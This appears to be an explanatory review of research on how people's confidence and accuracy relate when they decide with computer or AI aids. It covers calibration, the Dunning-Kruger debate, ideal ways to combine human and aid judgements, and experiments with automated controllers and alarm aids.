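# When Confidence and Accuracy Diverge in Computer-Aided Human Decisions

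## What confidence and accuracy are, and how each is measured

People who make decisions with a computer's help have beliefs about how good they are at the task and how good the computer is. Researchers have measured both beliefs in settings from alarm systems to chatbots, and compared them with how often the person and the computer were right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) use an invented example to illustrate how they measured what users believe about a model's answers. A person asks a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, a multiple-choice question. The model picks answer C and explains its choice. After reading the explanation, the person thinks there is a 95% chance that C is right. The model's own calculations give C a probability of 46%, which the person never sees, and the correct answer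 is A.

The model in this case is an aid, a computer system that gives a person advice, a warning or an answer while the person keeps the final decision. Four quantities matter when someone uses an aid. The person's accuracy is the share of cases they would get right alone, and the aid's accuracy is the share it gets right. Self-confidence is the person's stated belief that their own answer or performance is correct. Confidence in the aid, often called trust in older studies, is their belief that its output is correct. The 95% in the example is confidence in the aid. It doesn't show the person's self-confidence, since they may have had no idea of the answer or may have settled on C before reading any of the aid's output. Steyvers and colleagues used questions on which people without expertise do little better than guess, so they expected the ratings to reflect the explanation more than the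 reader's own knowledge.

Joint accuracy, the accuracy of the final decisions a person makes with the aid, is usually the outcome that matters in practice. Suppose a person gets 60% of cases right alone and the aid gets 80%. Following the aid every time yields 80%. To do better, the person has to correct the aid's wrong answers more often than they override its right ones, which takes some sense of whose judgement is better in each case. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on people advised by AI and found that 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, more than reported any other behavioural measure. When a joint decision goes wrong, the person's judgement of whether they or the aid caused the outcome is called attribution.

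### When confidence moves and accuracy does not

Confidence and accuracy mostly rise and fall together. A sharper image makes people both more accurate and more confident, and visual noise lowers both. Rahnev's 2026 review, *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making*, defines a dissociation as a case where one condition produces higher confidence than another but equal or lower accuracy. These exceptions are rare, and the effects are often moderate in size.

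A difference in confidence between two conditions with equal accuracy is more informative than overconfidence alone. If a group averages 80% confidence and 60% accuracy, the reason may be only that people prefer the upper end of a rating scale. That habit would raise ratings in every condition, so it cannot explain why the same people are more confident in one condition than in another when they are equally accurate in both. Something other than accuracy has affected their confidence, and it is probably what the experimenter deliberately changed between the conditions.

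Several examples in Rahnev's review come from outside perception. People expect to remember words in large type better than words in small type, though type size has almost no effect on recall. During training, Van Marcke and colleagues told randomly chosen participants that they were doing better or worse than others. This false feedback changed participants' confidence in the later test but not their accuracy. In what may be the earliest example, from 1981, Endel Tulving showed people two pictures and asked which one they had studied. They were more accurate but less confident when the wrong picture closely resembled the right one than when it resembled another picture from the study list. Confidence in an aid can also diverge from accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made users more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

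Researchers still dispute why this happens, but one possible explanation is variance neglect. In a simple example, an observer must say whether a pattern leans left or right. The internal evidence varies from trial to trial, with an average of −0.5 for left and +0.5 for right and a standard deviation of 1. The observer answers according to the sign of the evidence and reports high confidence whenever it is below −1 or above +1. This gives 69% accuracy, with high confidence on 38% of trials. If the distance between the two averages and the standard deviation both double, accuracy stays at 69%, but an observer who keeps the old cut-offs reports high confidence on 66% of trials.

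Confidence can diverge from accuracy in machines too. In *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks*, Shekhar and Rahnev trained image-recognition networks to judge tilted patterns and chose images that kept accuracy near 70%. When they raised the strength and variability of the images together, the networks' confidence rose, averaging above 90% in most cases. The most popular theory of the human effect assumed that people ignore evidence against their choice, but the networks have no built-in rule for doing this. So the confidence a decision aid displays can diverge from its accuracy without any human psychology being involved.

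### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. When well-calibrated people say they are 75% confident, they are right three quarters of the time. Overconfidence is the amount by which average confidence exceeds average accuracy. Discrimination is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, regardless of their average confidence. Steyvers and Peters (2025) apply the same definitions to people and AI systems in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*. They call discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity", where metacognition is the ability to judge one's own thinking.

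In an invented example, Ruth and Karl each answer ten questions, get six right, and report an average confidence of 80%. Both are overconfident by 20 points, but only Ruth's confidence distinguishes her right answers from her wrong ones. She gave 90% to each right answer and 65% to each wrong one, while Karl gave 80% to all ten.

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. Ruth's right answer has the higher rating in all 24, so her area is 1.0. Karl's pairs are all ties, so his area is 0.5, the value expected by chance. Anyone checking Ruth's work could start with her four lowest-rated answers, but Karl's ratings wouldn't help a checker decide where to start.

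Computer scientists often summarise calibration with the expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps in proportion to group size. Karl has one group, with a gap of 20 points. Ruth's answers at 90% were all right (a gap of 10) and her answers at 65% were all wrong (a gap of 65), for a weighted average of 32. Ruth therefore scores worse than Karl, although her ratings are far more useful. They are also easy to repair, because reading her 90% as "right" and her 65% as "wrong" makes them perfect. Reading Karl's 80% as 60% makes him calibrated but still uninformative. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) makes the corresponding point about AI aids, whose calibration engineers can often improve afterwards by rescaling the scores. Until someone does so, however, users will misread the numbers, as *Measuring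 (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) warns.

Both measures reflect more than self-knowledge. Steyvers and Peters note that apparent over- or underconfidence can be sensible, for instance when a confident error has much worse consequences than a hesitant one. Discrimination depends on skill. Someone with better information about the answers can also better tell which of their own answers are wrong, so two people may differ in discrimination only because one is better at the task.

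Researchers correct for this with a ratio. d′ ("d-prime") measures how well a person tells two kinds of item apart. It is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average internal evidence for one kind and the average for the other. The observer with the leaning patterns had a d′ of 1 in both conditions. Meta-d′ is the d′ that a person with perfect insight would need to produce the same confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives metacognitive efficiency, the proportion of the available information that reaches the ratings, as McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) explain in *Skill and self-knowledge*.

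### One answer or the whole test

All these measures except plain overconfidence require a confidence rating for every answer. Many studies instead ask people for a single estimate of their overall performance, such as how many of 20 questions they got right. A single estimate cannot show discrimination, and an accurate one may be due to insight or luck.

It also matters when people are asked how confident they are. People asked after a task can draw on how answering went, while people asked beforehand have only their existing beliefs about themselves and the test. In *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (2025), participants predicted an average of nearly 14 right answers out of 20. The predictions were too high in 55.5% of cases, and individual errors ranged from 16 points too high to 10 points too low.

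*Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* uses a standard division of overconfidence into overestimation of one's own performance, overplacement relative to other people, and overprecision, which is excessive certainty in one's beliefs. The same group can be overconfident on one of these measures and underconfident on another. Participants in *Overconfidence in ability to discern cancer misinformation* placed themselves at the 62nd percentile on average, about 10 percentile points too high, yet the median participant underestimated their own score by one point. Whether they count as overconfident therefore depends on whether the researcher asked about rank or score. When people have a decision aid, the total score they expect to get mainly affects whether they turn the aid on, while their confidence in a particular answer affects whether they accept advice about it.

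### The Dunning-Kruger effect

The best-known finding about self-confidence, the Dunning-Kruger effect, comes from people's estimates of how they did on a whole test. Those with the lowest scores overestimate themselves the most. In a test of logical reasoning that Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported in 1999, the bottom quarter of participants scored at around the 12th percentile but placed themselves, on average, at the 68th. Kruger and Dunning argued that judging an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it, so someone who cannot write a grammatical sentence also cannot spot an ungrammatical one. Such a person lacks both the skill and the means to notice that it is missing. Critics call this explanation the dual-burden account.

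Luck alone can produce much of the pattern. Suppose everyone in a class has the ability to get 12 questions out of 20, and everyone estimates 13. A student who has a bad day and scores 9 appears to overestimate by 4, while one who scores 15 appears to underestimate by 2, even though both have the same ability and insight. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it is strongest when researchers use the same test score to sort people by ability and to measure their error. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, add that the limits of the scale also contribute, because a person with the lowest possible score can only overestimate.

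Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, replies that the effect survives better methods. In one study, researchers sorted economics students by their grades in earlier courses, compared their exam estimates with their exam results, and still found the pattern, though somewhat reduced. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*, accept that the pattern is strong but dispute the explanation. They argue that any two imperfectly correlated quantities show regression to the mean, however well they are measured, and that if people in general guess too high, the weakest performers will overestimate themselves the most.

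Both camps cite *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, in which Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths repeated two of the 1999 tests with about 3,500 people each. Their model describes a person who starts with a belief about their own ability and revises it after judging whether each answer was right. It includes a probability of misjudging an answer, where 0.5 means guessing. One version gave everybody the same probability, and another let it fall as scores rose. The second version fitted better on both tests, which supports Dunning. But in the best fit for the grammar test, the probability fell only from 0.45 for someone with no right answers to 0.35 for someone with a perfect score. When Jansen and colleagues sorted people into quarters by score, as the original research had, the two versions were hard to tell apart. These results support McIntosh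 and Della Sala's conclusion that poorer insight explains a small fraction of the pattern.

A more direct test is to have people rate their confidence after every answer. McIntosh and colleagues gave 151 students and graduates 48 puzzles to establish their skill, then 90 more on which they rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4. Participants then estimated their total score and rank. The Dunning-Kruger pattern appeared in these whole-test estimates. Weaker performers were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but their metacognitive efficiency was no lower, and they were less confident in individual answers than strong performers. In a statistical model, test performance accounted for the pattern, and differences in metacognition slightly reduced it.

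The results since then have not lined up behind either side:

- Lebuda, Hofer and colleagues (2024), in *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity*, report what their title announces, from two studies with 425 and 317 people.
- Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025), in *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, do find the effect in a British birth cohort, with ability measured by 18 tests taken between the ages of 5 and 16.
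- Coutinho, O'Sullivan and Abuelenien (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect*, a conference poster, tested 383 undergraduates on English and found low performers highly confident in right and wrong answers alike, which is the reverse of the puzzle result.
- Dawson and de Meza (2026), in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, argue that overconfidence evolved as a credible signal of ability, because the mistakes it causes cost able people less. According to the University of Bath's *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head*, the most able come out as the most overconfident once the analysis allows for chance in both scores and estimates.

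The type of task may explain some of the disagreement. Dunning says the effect is strongest where people confidently apply a wrong rule, such as assuming that compound interest grows linearly, and McIntosh and Della Sala accept that such cases may be genuine. Abstract puzzles probably leave less room for a wrong rule than English usage does. On balance, the pattern is real, but the evidence for the dual-burden account of it is weak. A low scorer's inflated estimate of their score on a whole test is poor evidence that they will be confident and ignore good advice on any given question.

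### Reliance and trust

Over-reliance means following an aid when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. To observe either one properly, an experimenter needs the person's answer before the advice as well as after it. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected both. The cases that carry information are those where one party starts out right and the other wrong:

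| Person's first answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the aid |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

If the person and the aid make the same mistake from the start, the final answer is wrong, but the aid may have changed nothing. Older scoring methods still count this as over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues introduced a method in 2023 that excludes such cases, and 10 of the 22 experiments use it. It measures how often people switch to correct advice after a wrong first answer, and how often they keep a correct first answer against wrong advice.

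Trust questionnaires cannot replace these counts, because they measure a general attitude to the system, while reliance is what a person does in each case. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, or distrust it but have to use it anyway. Even a trust rating that perfectly predicted how often someone follows the aid would not show whether they follow it in the right cases. Suppose an aid is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and two users each follow it 80 times. One follows it in exactly the 80 cases where it is right and makes 100 correct decisions. The other picks the 80 cases at random and, on average, follows 16 wrong answers, rejects 16 right ones and makes 68 correct decisions, 12 fewer than the aid alone.

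## How an ideal decision maker would weigh its own judgement against an aid's

Researchers compare people with an ideal decision maker who sees only what the person sees but makes the best possible use of it. This is more realistic than expecting people to follow an aid exactly when it is right, which would require them to know the answers already. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, a study of people with artificial advisers, defines the ideal choice on each trial as the one most likely to be correct given everything the participant could know, including what they have learned about the adviser. This decision maker still makes mistakes, but its confidence matches its accuracy.

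### When the person and the aid disagree

Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely beforehand. The person is right with probability h and the aid with probability a. Their errors are independent, which means that the aid is no more likely to be wrong on the cases the person gets wrong. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. The person is right and the aid wrong in h(1 − a) of all cases, and the reverse happens in (1 − h)a. The chance that the person is right in a disagreement is therefore:

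h(1 − a) / [h(1 − a) + (1 − h)a]

A person who is 60% accurate and an aid that is 80% accurate disagree in 44% of cases. The person is right and the aid is wrong in 12% of all cases, or 27% of the disagreements. An ideal decision maker in the person's place would therefore switch to the aid's answer whenever they disagreed, and would be 73% confident in it.

The calculation is quicker in odds. An accuracy of 60% is odds of 1.5 to 1, and 80% is 4 to 1. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.375 to 1, which is 27% again. This is the two-judge case of a rule that Nitzan and Paroush published in 1982 and that Berend and Kontorovich (2013) start from in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*. When independent judges vote on a yes-or-no question, the best decision comes from weighting each vote by the logarithm of that judge's odds of being right, which with only two judges always means following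 the more accurate one.

Now suppose the person is still 60% accurate but believes they are 90% accurate, which is odds of 9 to 1. Dividing by 4 gives 2.25 to 1, or a 69% chance that they are right, so they overrule the aid whenever the two disagree. Their final accuracy is 60%, the same as without the aid, when following it would have given them 80%. They reason correctly from a false belief about their own accuracy. If they had put their accuracy at 75%, they would still have followed the aid and lost nothing. Any belief above 80% lowers their final accuracy by the full 20 points.

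Even the ideal decision maker reaches only 80% accuracy here. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) gives a short proof that, with two independent yes-or-no judges, the best rule is to always follow the more accurate one. To beat the aid, the person needs to know something about the individual case.

### When they agree

The same reasoning gives the chance that both are right when they agree:

ha / [ha + (1 − h)(1 − a)]

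When the 60% person and the 80% aid agree, the probability that their answer is right is 0.48 divided by 0.56, or 86%. (In odds, 1.5 times 4 is 6 to 1.) So a person who was 60% confident should become 86% confident when the aid gives the same answer. The person can be right to become more confident even though their answer, and therefore its accuracy, hasn't changed. The answers on which the two agree were already right 86% of the time, and the person now knows that this is one of them. The ideal decision maker is 86% confident in the 56% of cases where the two agree and 73% confident in the rest. That averages 80%, which equals the ideal decision maker's accuracy.

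People's confidence does move in this direction. In *Perceptual judgments are resistant to the advisor's perceived level of trustworthiness*, confidence averaged 70 when a participant's decision matched the advice and 55.6 when it did not. The adviser's apparent trustworthiness made no significant difference. Some of the gap in confidence may come from easy trials, where people are more confident and also more likely to agree with good advice.

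Agreement is stronger evidence when there are more answers to choose from, because two wrong answers need not match. With four options and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the same person and aid have a 95% chance of being right when they agree. Agreement is also stronger evidence when more advisers agree. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) work out what someone sees when they put one yes-or-no question to many equally accurate, independent advisers. If 14 advisers who are each 70% accurate split 8 to 6, the majority is right 84.5% of the time. Two such advisers who agree are right equally often, because only the margin of votes matters. Splits are normal even in good panels. With 20 advisers who are each 90% accurate, at least two disagree with the rest about 61% of the time, while the majority is almost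 never wrong.

All of this assumes that the person's and the aid's errors are independent. If the aid makes exactly the same errors as the person, it always agrees with them, and its agreement should leave their confidence at 60%. An aid with a different accuracy can't make exactly the same errors, but the errors can still overlap. Suppose the 80% aid is wrong only on cases the person also gets wrong. The two then agree on 80% of cases and are both right on 60% of all cases, so the person should be 75% confident when the aid agrees. That is lower than the 86% for independent errors but still higher than 60%. When they disagree, the aid is always right.

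Overlap can also arise because the aid has already used all the evidence the person has. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) considers an aid whose probabilities reflect all the available evidence, and a person who answers from some part of it. The usual way to combine them is to multiply the aid's probability for each possible answer by the chance of the person's response if that answer were true, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. With such an aid, this always gives a wrong probability if the person's answers are informative at all. For example, when the aid gives an answer 80% and a person who is right 60% of the time agrees, the calculation returns 86%, but the right figure is still 80%.

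In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) call it correlation neglect when people treat an aid's advice as independent of their own information even though both rest partly on the same evidence. This mistake can leave people worse off than having no aid. Suppose a person estimates a quantity by averaging four equally noisy readings, and the aid passes on one of those readings as its own. The person counts that reading twice by averaging it in as a fifth. The variance of their estimate rises from 0.25 to 0.28 of a single reading's variance, while they believe it has fallen to 0.20.

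Amin and colleagues show that, in general, the benefit of an aid is the value of what it adds to the person's knowledge, minus a penalty for using it badly. In their model, people who neglect correlation still gain from an aid when little of its information overlaps with theirs. With moderate overlap, a weak aid makes their decisions worse and a stronger one improves them. With high overlap, they do best alone until the aid is good enough to decide without them. The model assumes that people never learn to use the aid better, and its prediction that automation is eventually the best option depends on that assumption.

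### The signal-detection benchmark

The formulas so far treat every case as equally hard. In practice, some X-rays are obvious and others are not, and both the person and the aid have stronger evidence on some cases than on others. Signal detection theory, from which d′ comes, allows for this. Suppose the person's d′ is d₁ and the aid's is d₂, and the noise in each one's evidence has a standard deviation of 1. The ideal decision maker multiplies each party's evidence by that party's d′ and adds the results. In the sum, the averages for the two kinds of item are d₁² + d₂² apart, and if the noise is independent its standard deviation is √(d₁² + d₂²). Dividing the distance by the standard deviation gives the combined sensitivity:

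d′ (combined) = √(d₁² + d₂²)

If the person's sensitivity is 1 and the aid's is 2, their combined sensitivity is √5, or about 2.24. When both kinds of item are equally common and the decision maker favours neither answer, the person alone would be correct about 69% of the time, the aid alone 84% and the two together 87%.

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, compare this ideal with several simpler ways of combining two judgements. For sensitivities of 1 and 2, the models give these results:

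| How the person uses the aid | Correct |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 69% |
| Flips a coin whenever the two disagree | 77% |
| Follows it at random as often as it is right (84% of the time) | 82% |
| Always follows it | 84% |
| Hears only "yes" or "no" from it, and adjusts ideally how much evidence of their own they need | 85% |
| Sees how strong its evidence is, and gives both parties equal weight | 86% |
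| Sees how strong its evidence is, and uses ideal weights | 87% |

When the aid is this much better than the person, following it gives almost all of the benefit. Compared with following the aid, ideal weighting adds only three percentage points of accuracy, while settling disagreements by coin flip loses seven. Combining judgements helps more when the person and the aid are equally good. If both have a sensitivity of 1, each is 69% correct alone, and ideal weighting raises this to 76%. When Bartlett and McCarley tested people with a 93%-accurate aid, performance came closest to the predictions of the two least efficient models.

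### When overruling the aid pays

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for joint accuracy based on how often people follow correct advice and how often they follow incorrect advice. It can be used to work out how selectively a person must overrule a more accurate aid to beat it. For the person who is right 60% of the time and the aid that is right 80% of the time, both are right in 48% of cases. In another 32%, only the aid is right and could correct the person. In 12%, only the person is right and the aid could mislead them. Someone who rejects a fifth of the good advice when they are wrong loses 6.4 percentage points of accuracy. To be more accurate than the aid, they must then reject more than 53% of the bad advice when they are right.

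In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) turn this into a general condition for yes-or-no questions. The result does not require independence, but it assumes the person never changes an answer that matches the aid's. Final decisions are more accurate than the aid if and only if the person is right in more than half of the cases where they overrule it. They are more accurate than the person alone if and only if the aid is right in more than half of the cases where the person adopts its answer over their own.

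Campagner and colleagues applied their framework to seven sets of clinical decisions. In three, the final decisions were more accurate than either the clinicians or the aid alone. In the other four, the aid was more accurate than the clinicians. Radiologists reading knee scans, one of those four sets, overruled the aid 440 times and were right 202 times (46%). Their final accuracy was 77%, between their own 76% and the aid's 80%. Campagner and colleagues suggest that a strong aid discourages people from correcting it, which they call a "dominance trap". But the same pattern would also follow from arithmetic alone. The better the aid is relative to the person, the less often the person is right when they disagree, so the harder it is to be right in more than half of the overrulings. Seven data sets are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

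Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that a fixed rule for turning the calibrated probabilities of two or more parties into a yes-or-no decision will sometimes do worse than the least accurate party, unless it essentially always defers to the same one. This is compatible with the signal-detection benchmark, which assumes independent noise, because the theorem allows errors to overlap in any way. A rule that works for one pairing of person and aid may therefore fail for another. Peng and colleagues do identify one arrangement with a guarantee, in which one party corrects only the other's obvious errors.

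### The confidence-versus-trust rule

Research on alarm systems has long used a simpler account of reliance on aids, which Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, call the "confidence vs. trust hypothesis". According to this hypothesis, people use the aid when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and otherwise decide for themselves. The rule has a sound basis as advice, because in the disagreement formula the person is more likely to be right than the aid exactly when h is greater than a.

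How well the rule works depends on whether people compare confidence overall or case by case. If they compare overall impressions of themselves and the aid, they always follow the same party, so at best they match the better one's accuracy, which is 84% with sensitivities of 1 and 2. If they compare confidence case by case, and both confidences are calibrated, they reach the ideal 87%. When the person's evidence and the aid's point in opposite directions, the stronger piece decides the sign of the weighted sum, so taking the more confident answer gives the same decision as adding up the evidence.

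Pairs of people can use this version too. *Does interaction matter?* describes earlier work in which always taking the more confident person's answer did better than either member of a pair, with no discussion between them. It backfires when confidence is misleading. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* cites experiments by Koriat in which pairs kept relying on confidence in such cases and did worse than individuals.

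An aid can therefore be more useful if its confidence indicates when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time on the two thirds of cases where its confidence is high, and 50% of the time on the rest, which makes it 80% accurate overall. A person who is 60% accurate on both kinds of case can follow the aid when its confidence is high and decide alone otherwise, and will get 83% right. With an aid that is 82% accurate but equally confident about everything, the same person can get at most 82% right. *Beyond Accuracy* derives the general result, including the exception that the aid's discrimination makes no difference to someone who is only guessing, since they should always follow the aid.

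Choosing the more confident judgement in each case can miss the best answer, even when both confidences are perfectly calibrated. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an aid each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%, so if both flag a patient, each on its own should still be 93.5% confident that the patient is healthy. Comparing those confidences also gives "healthy", but two independent flags together raise the chance of disease to 83.1%.

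When there are more than two options, the most probable answer can be one that neither the person nor the aid ranked first. Suppose a person gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5%, and an independent aid gives them 5%, 45% and 50%. If all three answers were equally likely to begin with, combining their evidence gives B a probability of 80%.

Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment with 80 students did not support the idea that people actually follow the rule. Trust in the alarm system was related to one of the two measures of reliance, and self-confidence was related to neither.

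### Why confidence drifts from accuracy

An ideal decision maker needs to know h, a and how far the errors overlap. People often have little good evidence about any of these, but they can see how the aid words its answers. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations impressed users and in effect inflated their estimate of a. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, suggests that fluent explanations may also inflate self-confidence, because it is hard to tell whether one has understood a smooth explanation or only read it. This is plausible, but the experiments measured users' confidence in the answers, not in themselves.

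Agreement misleads people most when they haven't formed their own view first. Someone who reads the aid's answer before thinking about the question will often end up agreeing with it, and that agreement is no evidence that the answer is right. Asking a second chatbot helps less than it seems to, since models share training data and can make the same mistakes. Sasahara and colleagues point out that a panel looks the same whether its members are all right or all wrong.

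Without feedback, people may only be able to judge an aid's accuracy by how often it agrees with them, and overconfidence distorts that judgement. The 60% person and the 80% aid agree on 56% of cases. If the person believes they are 90% accurate, that agreement rate implies that the aid is only about 57.5% accurate. Their overconfidence therefore leads them to underrate the aid, and they have no way to discover either mistake. By the same logic, an aid that copied their answers would seem excellent. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* tests the related hypothesis that people prefer advisers who agree with them and that feedback weakens this preference.

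People may also mistake an answer they can easily get for something they know. A novice with a chatbot can produce work that looks like an expert's, but Koch describes part of that competence as lying in the system. When researchers ask "how well did you do?" after someone has used an aid, the question is ambiguous. Wiczorek and Meyer note that their participants' confidence after working with the alarm system may have combined their own ability with the system's. Suppose someone who is right 60% of the time alone follows an aid that is right 80% of the time, and reports 80% confidence. That confidence is exactly right for the aided decisions. The person is overconfident only if they also expect to be right 80% of the time without the aid.

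### The metacognitive decoupling account

Koch's paper combines several of these ideas into an account of how AI affects self-assessment, which Koch calls "AI-mediated metacognitive decoupling". The account is conceptual and draws on existing studies rather than new data. Koch argues against the popular claim that chatbots simply strengthen the Dunning-Kruger effect. That claim compares how competent people are with how competent they think they are. Koch also considers the quality of the work they produce and the calibration of their confidence. Decoupling occurs when an aid improves people's work much more than their understanding, they judge themselves by the work, and their calibration gets worse or fails to improve.

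The account explains why someone can perform better with an aid and still overestimate themselves. It also suggests that people with other evidence of their ability, such as expertise or outside feedback, are at less risk. But it is loose enough to fit many results, because Koch doesn't specify how much more the work must improve than the understanding, and expects different users to become overconfident or underconfident depending on where their confidence comes from.

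Koch relies most on a chatbot experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, in which the Dunning-Kruger pattern flattened or disappeared. An aid could also produce this result just by narrowing the range of scores, which is a simpler explanation. Suppose the weakest group scores 8 without an aid, the strongest scores 16, and everyone estimates 14. The weakest overestimate by 6 and the strongest underestimate by 2, so their errors differ by 8 points. If an aid raises the scores to 13 and 17 and everyone now estimates 17, the difference shrinks to 4, though nobody has become better or worse at judging themselves.

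Koch offers three predictions:

- AI help will often improve people's work more than their calibration, especially where the work is easy to judge on the surface and the reasoning behind it is hard to inspect.
- Explanations that are merely fluent will raise confidence more than calibration, while explanations that show users where their reasoning differs from the model's will improve calibration.
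- Aids that complete tasks without giving users practice in reasoning will produce larger immediate gains but weaker performance once the aid is gone.

Koch acknowledges that most existing studies cover only part of the model, and that they come mainly from law-school admission questions, mathematics tutoring and surveys of office workers. A proper test would measure all four quantities in the same people. Researchers could randomly assign participants to work with or without an aid, have them rate their confidence in each answer, and test everyone later without it. They would also need to ask people separately how well they did with the aid and how well they would do alone. Varying the polish of the aid's answers without changing their accuracy would show whether people judge themselves by how the work looks. If polish raised people's estimates of their unaided ability but not their unaided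 scores, that would be strong evidence for decoupling. If it raised only their estimates of aided performance, in line with their actual results, they would be judging the combination correctly and the account would be wrong about them.

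## Detection and control experiments with aids of known reliability

To compare people with the ideal decision maker, researchers need to know how accurate both the person and the aid are. In a laboratory, experimenters create the cases, so they know every correct answer. They program the aid to be right on, say, 90% of the cases, and measure how accurate each person is without it. If the final decisions are less accurate than the two could achieve together, the cause is probably how the person used the aid. Experimenters can also change the aid's accuracy while keeping the task the same, and see whether people's confidence in the aid, or in themselves, changes to match.

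### Choosing between manual and automatic control

The confidence-versus-trust rule draws heavily on work by John Lee and Neville Moray, who had people run a simulated pasteurization plant. Operators could switch between controlling the plant by hand and using three automatic controllers. A controller is an extreme kind of aid because it acts on its own until the operator takes over. The plant sometimes developed faults, and operators rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control.

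*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four of these experiments, and Lee and Moray published the main results in a journal in 1994. Subtracting operators' self-confidence rating from their trust rating gives a score that is positive when they trust the controllers more than themselves. Operators with higher scores tended to use automatic control, and those with lower scores tended to work by hand. A statistical model built on the two ratings accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the three controllers. The model also described operators' behaviour in another experiment with different faults.

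Those percentages overstate the predictive power of the difference score. The time-series model, which can use earlier values to predict later ones, also gave each operator a separate bias towards manual or automatic control. If an operator nearly always chooses manual control, that choice is easy to predict without measuring their current trust in the controllers.

Operators also favoured manual control in a way the rule doesn't capture. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) examined what operators did before severe accidents. When disturbances made the plant hard to control by hand, very few operators switched to automatic control, and the rest kept controlling it by hand even when this led to catastrophic failure. When faults made automatic control impossible, operators did switch to manual control. The two situations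 are not exact opposites, because operators had little choice when automatic control was impossible. But the first shows that people can be failing at a task and still not switch to automation.

Later experiments support the rule for this kind of choice. In the thesis *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use*, people managed a simulated warehouse or looked for hostile ships, and decided when to use automation. Those who trusted it more and themselves less used it more. Making the warehouse task harder did not change people's self-confidence, so the rule would predict no change in how much they used automation, and there was none.

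### Advice that is always on the screen

With most aids, people are shown advice and decide how to use it, rather than choosing between doing the task themselves and handing it over. Wiczorek and Meyer tested the rule in this setting with 80 students, who played quality inspectors and judged from the length of some bars whether a product was faulty. Half of the products were faulty. One second after each picture appeared, a red signal recommended rejecting the product or a green signal recommended passing it. Students gained ten points for a correct decision and lost ten for a wrong one, and more points improved their chances in a cash lottery.

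Half the students had an aid that was right 90% of the time, and half had one that was right 70% of the time. Alone, the students had an average d′ of 1.8, equivalent to about 81% correct, so the 90% aid was clearly better than they were and the 70% aid clearly worse. Everyone received feedback in training, but in the main trials only half of each group learned after each decision whether they had been right.

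| Condition | d′ of the aid alone | d′ of the decisions | Confidence in the decisions (1–5) | Trust in the aid (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | – | 1.8 | 3.5 | – |
| Better aid, feedback | 2.6 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Better aid, no feedback | 2.6 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Worse aid, feedback | 1.05 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Worse aid, no feedback | 1.05 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 |

The better aid improved decisions significantly only when students also had feedback, and even then they did slightly worse than the aid did on its own. The worse aid made them less accurate than they had been without it, and feedback made no difference.

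Wiczorek and Meyer say that students should have ignored the worse aid, which is right for someone who can only follow an aid or ignore it. But if the aid's errors were unrelated to the students' own, an ideal user would have gained a little from it, reaching a d′ of about 2.0, and would have reached about 2.8 with the better aid.

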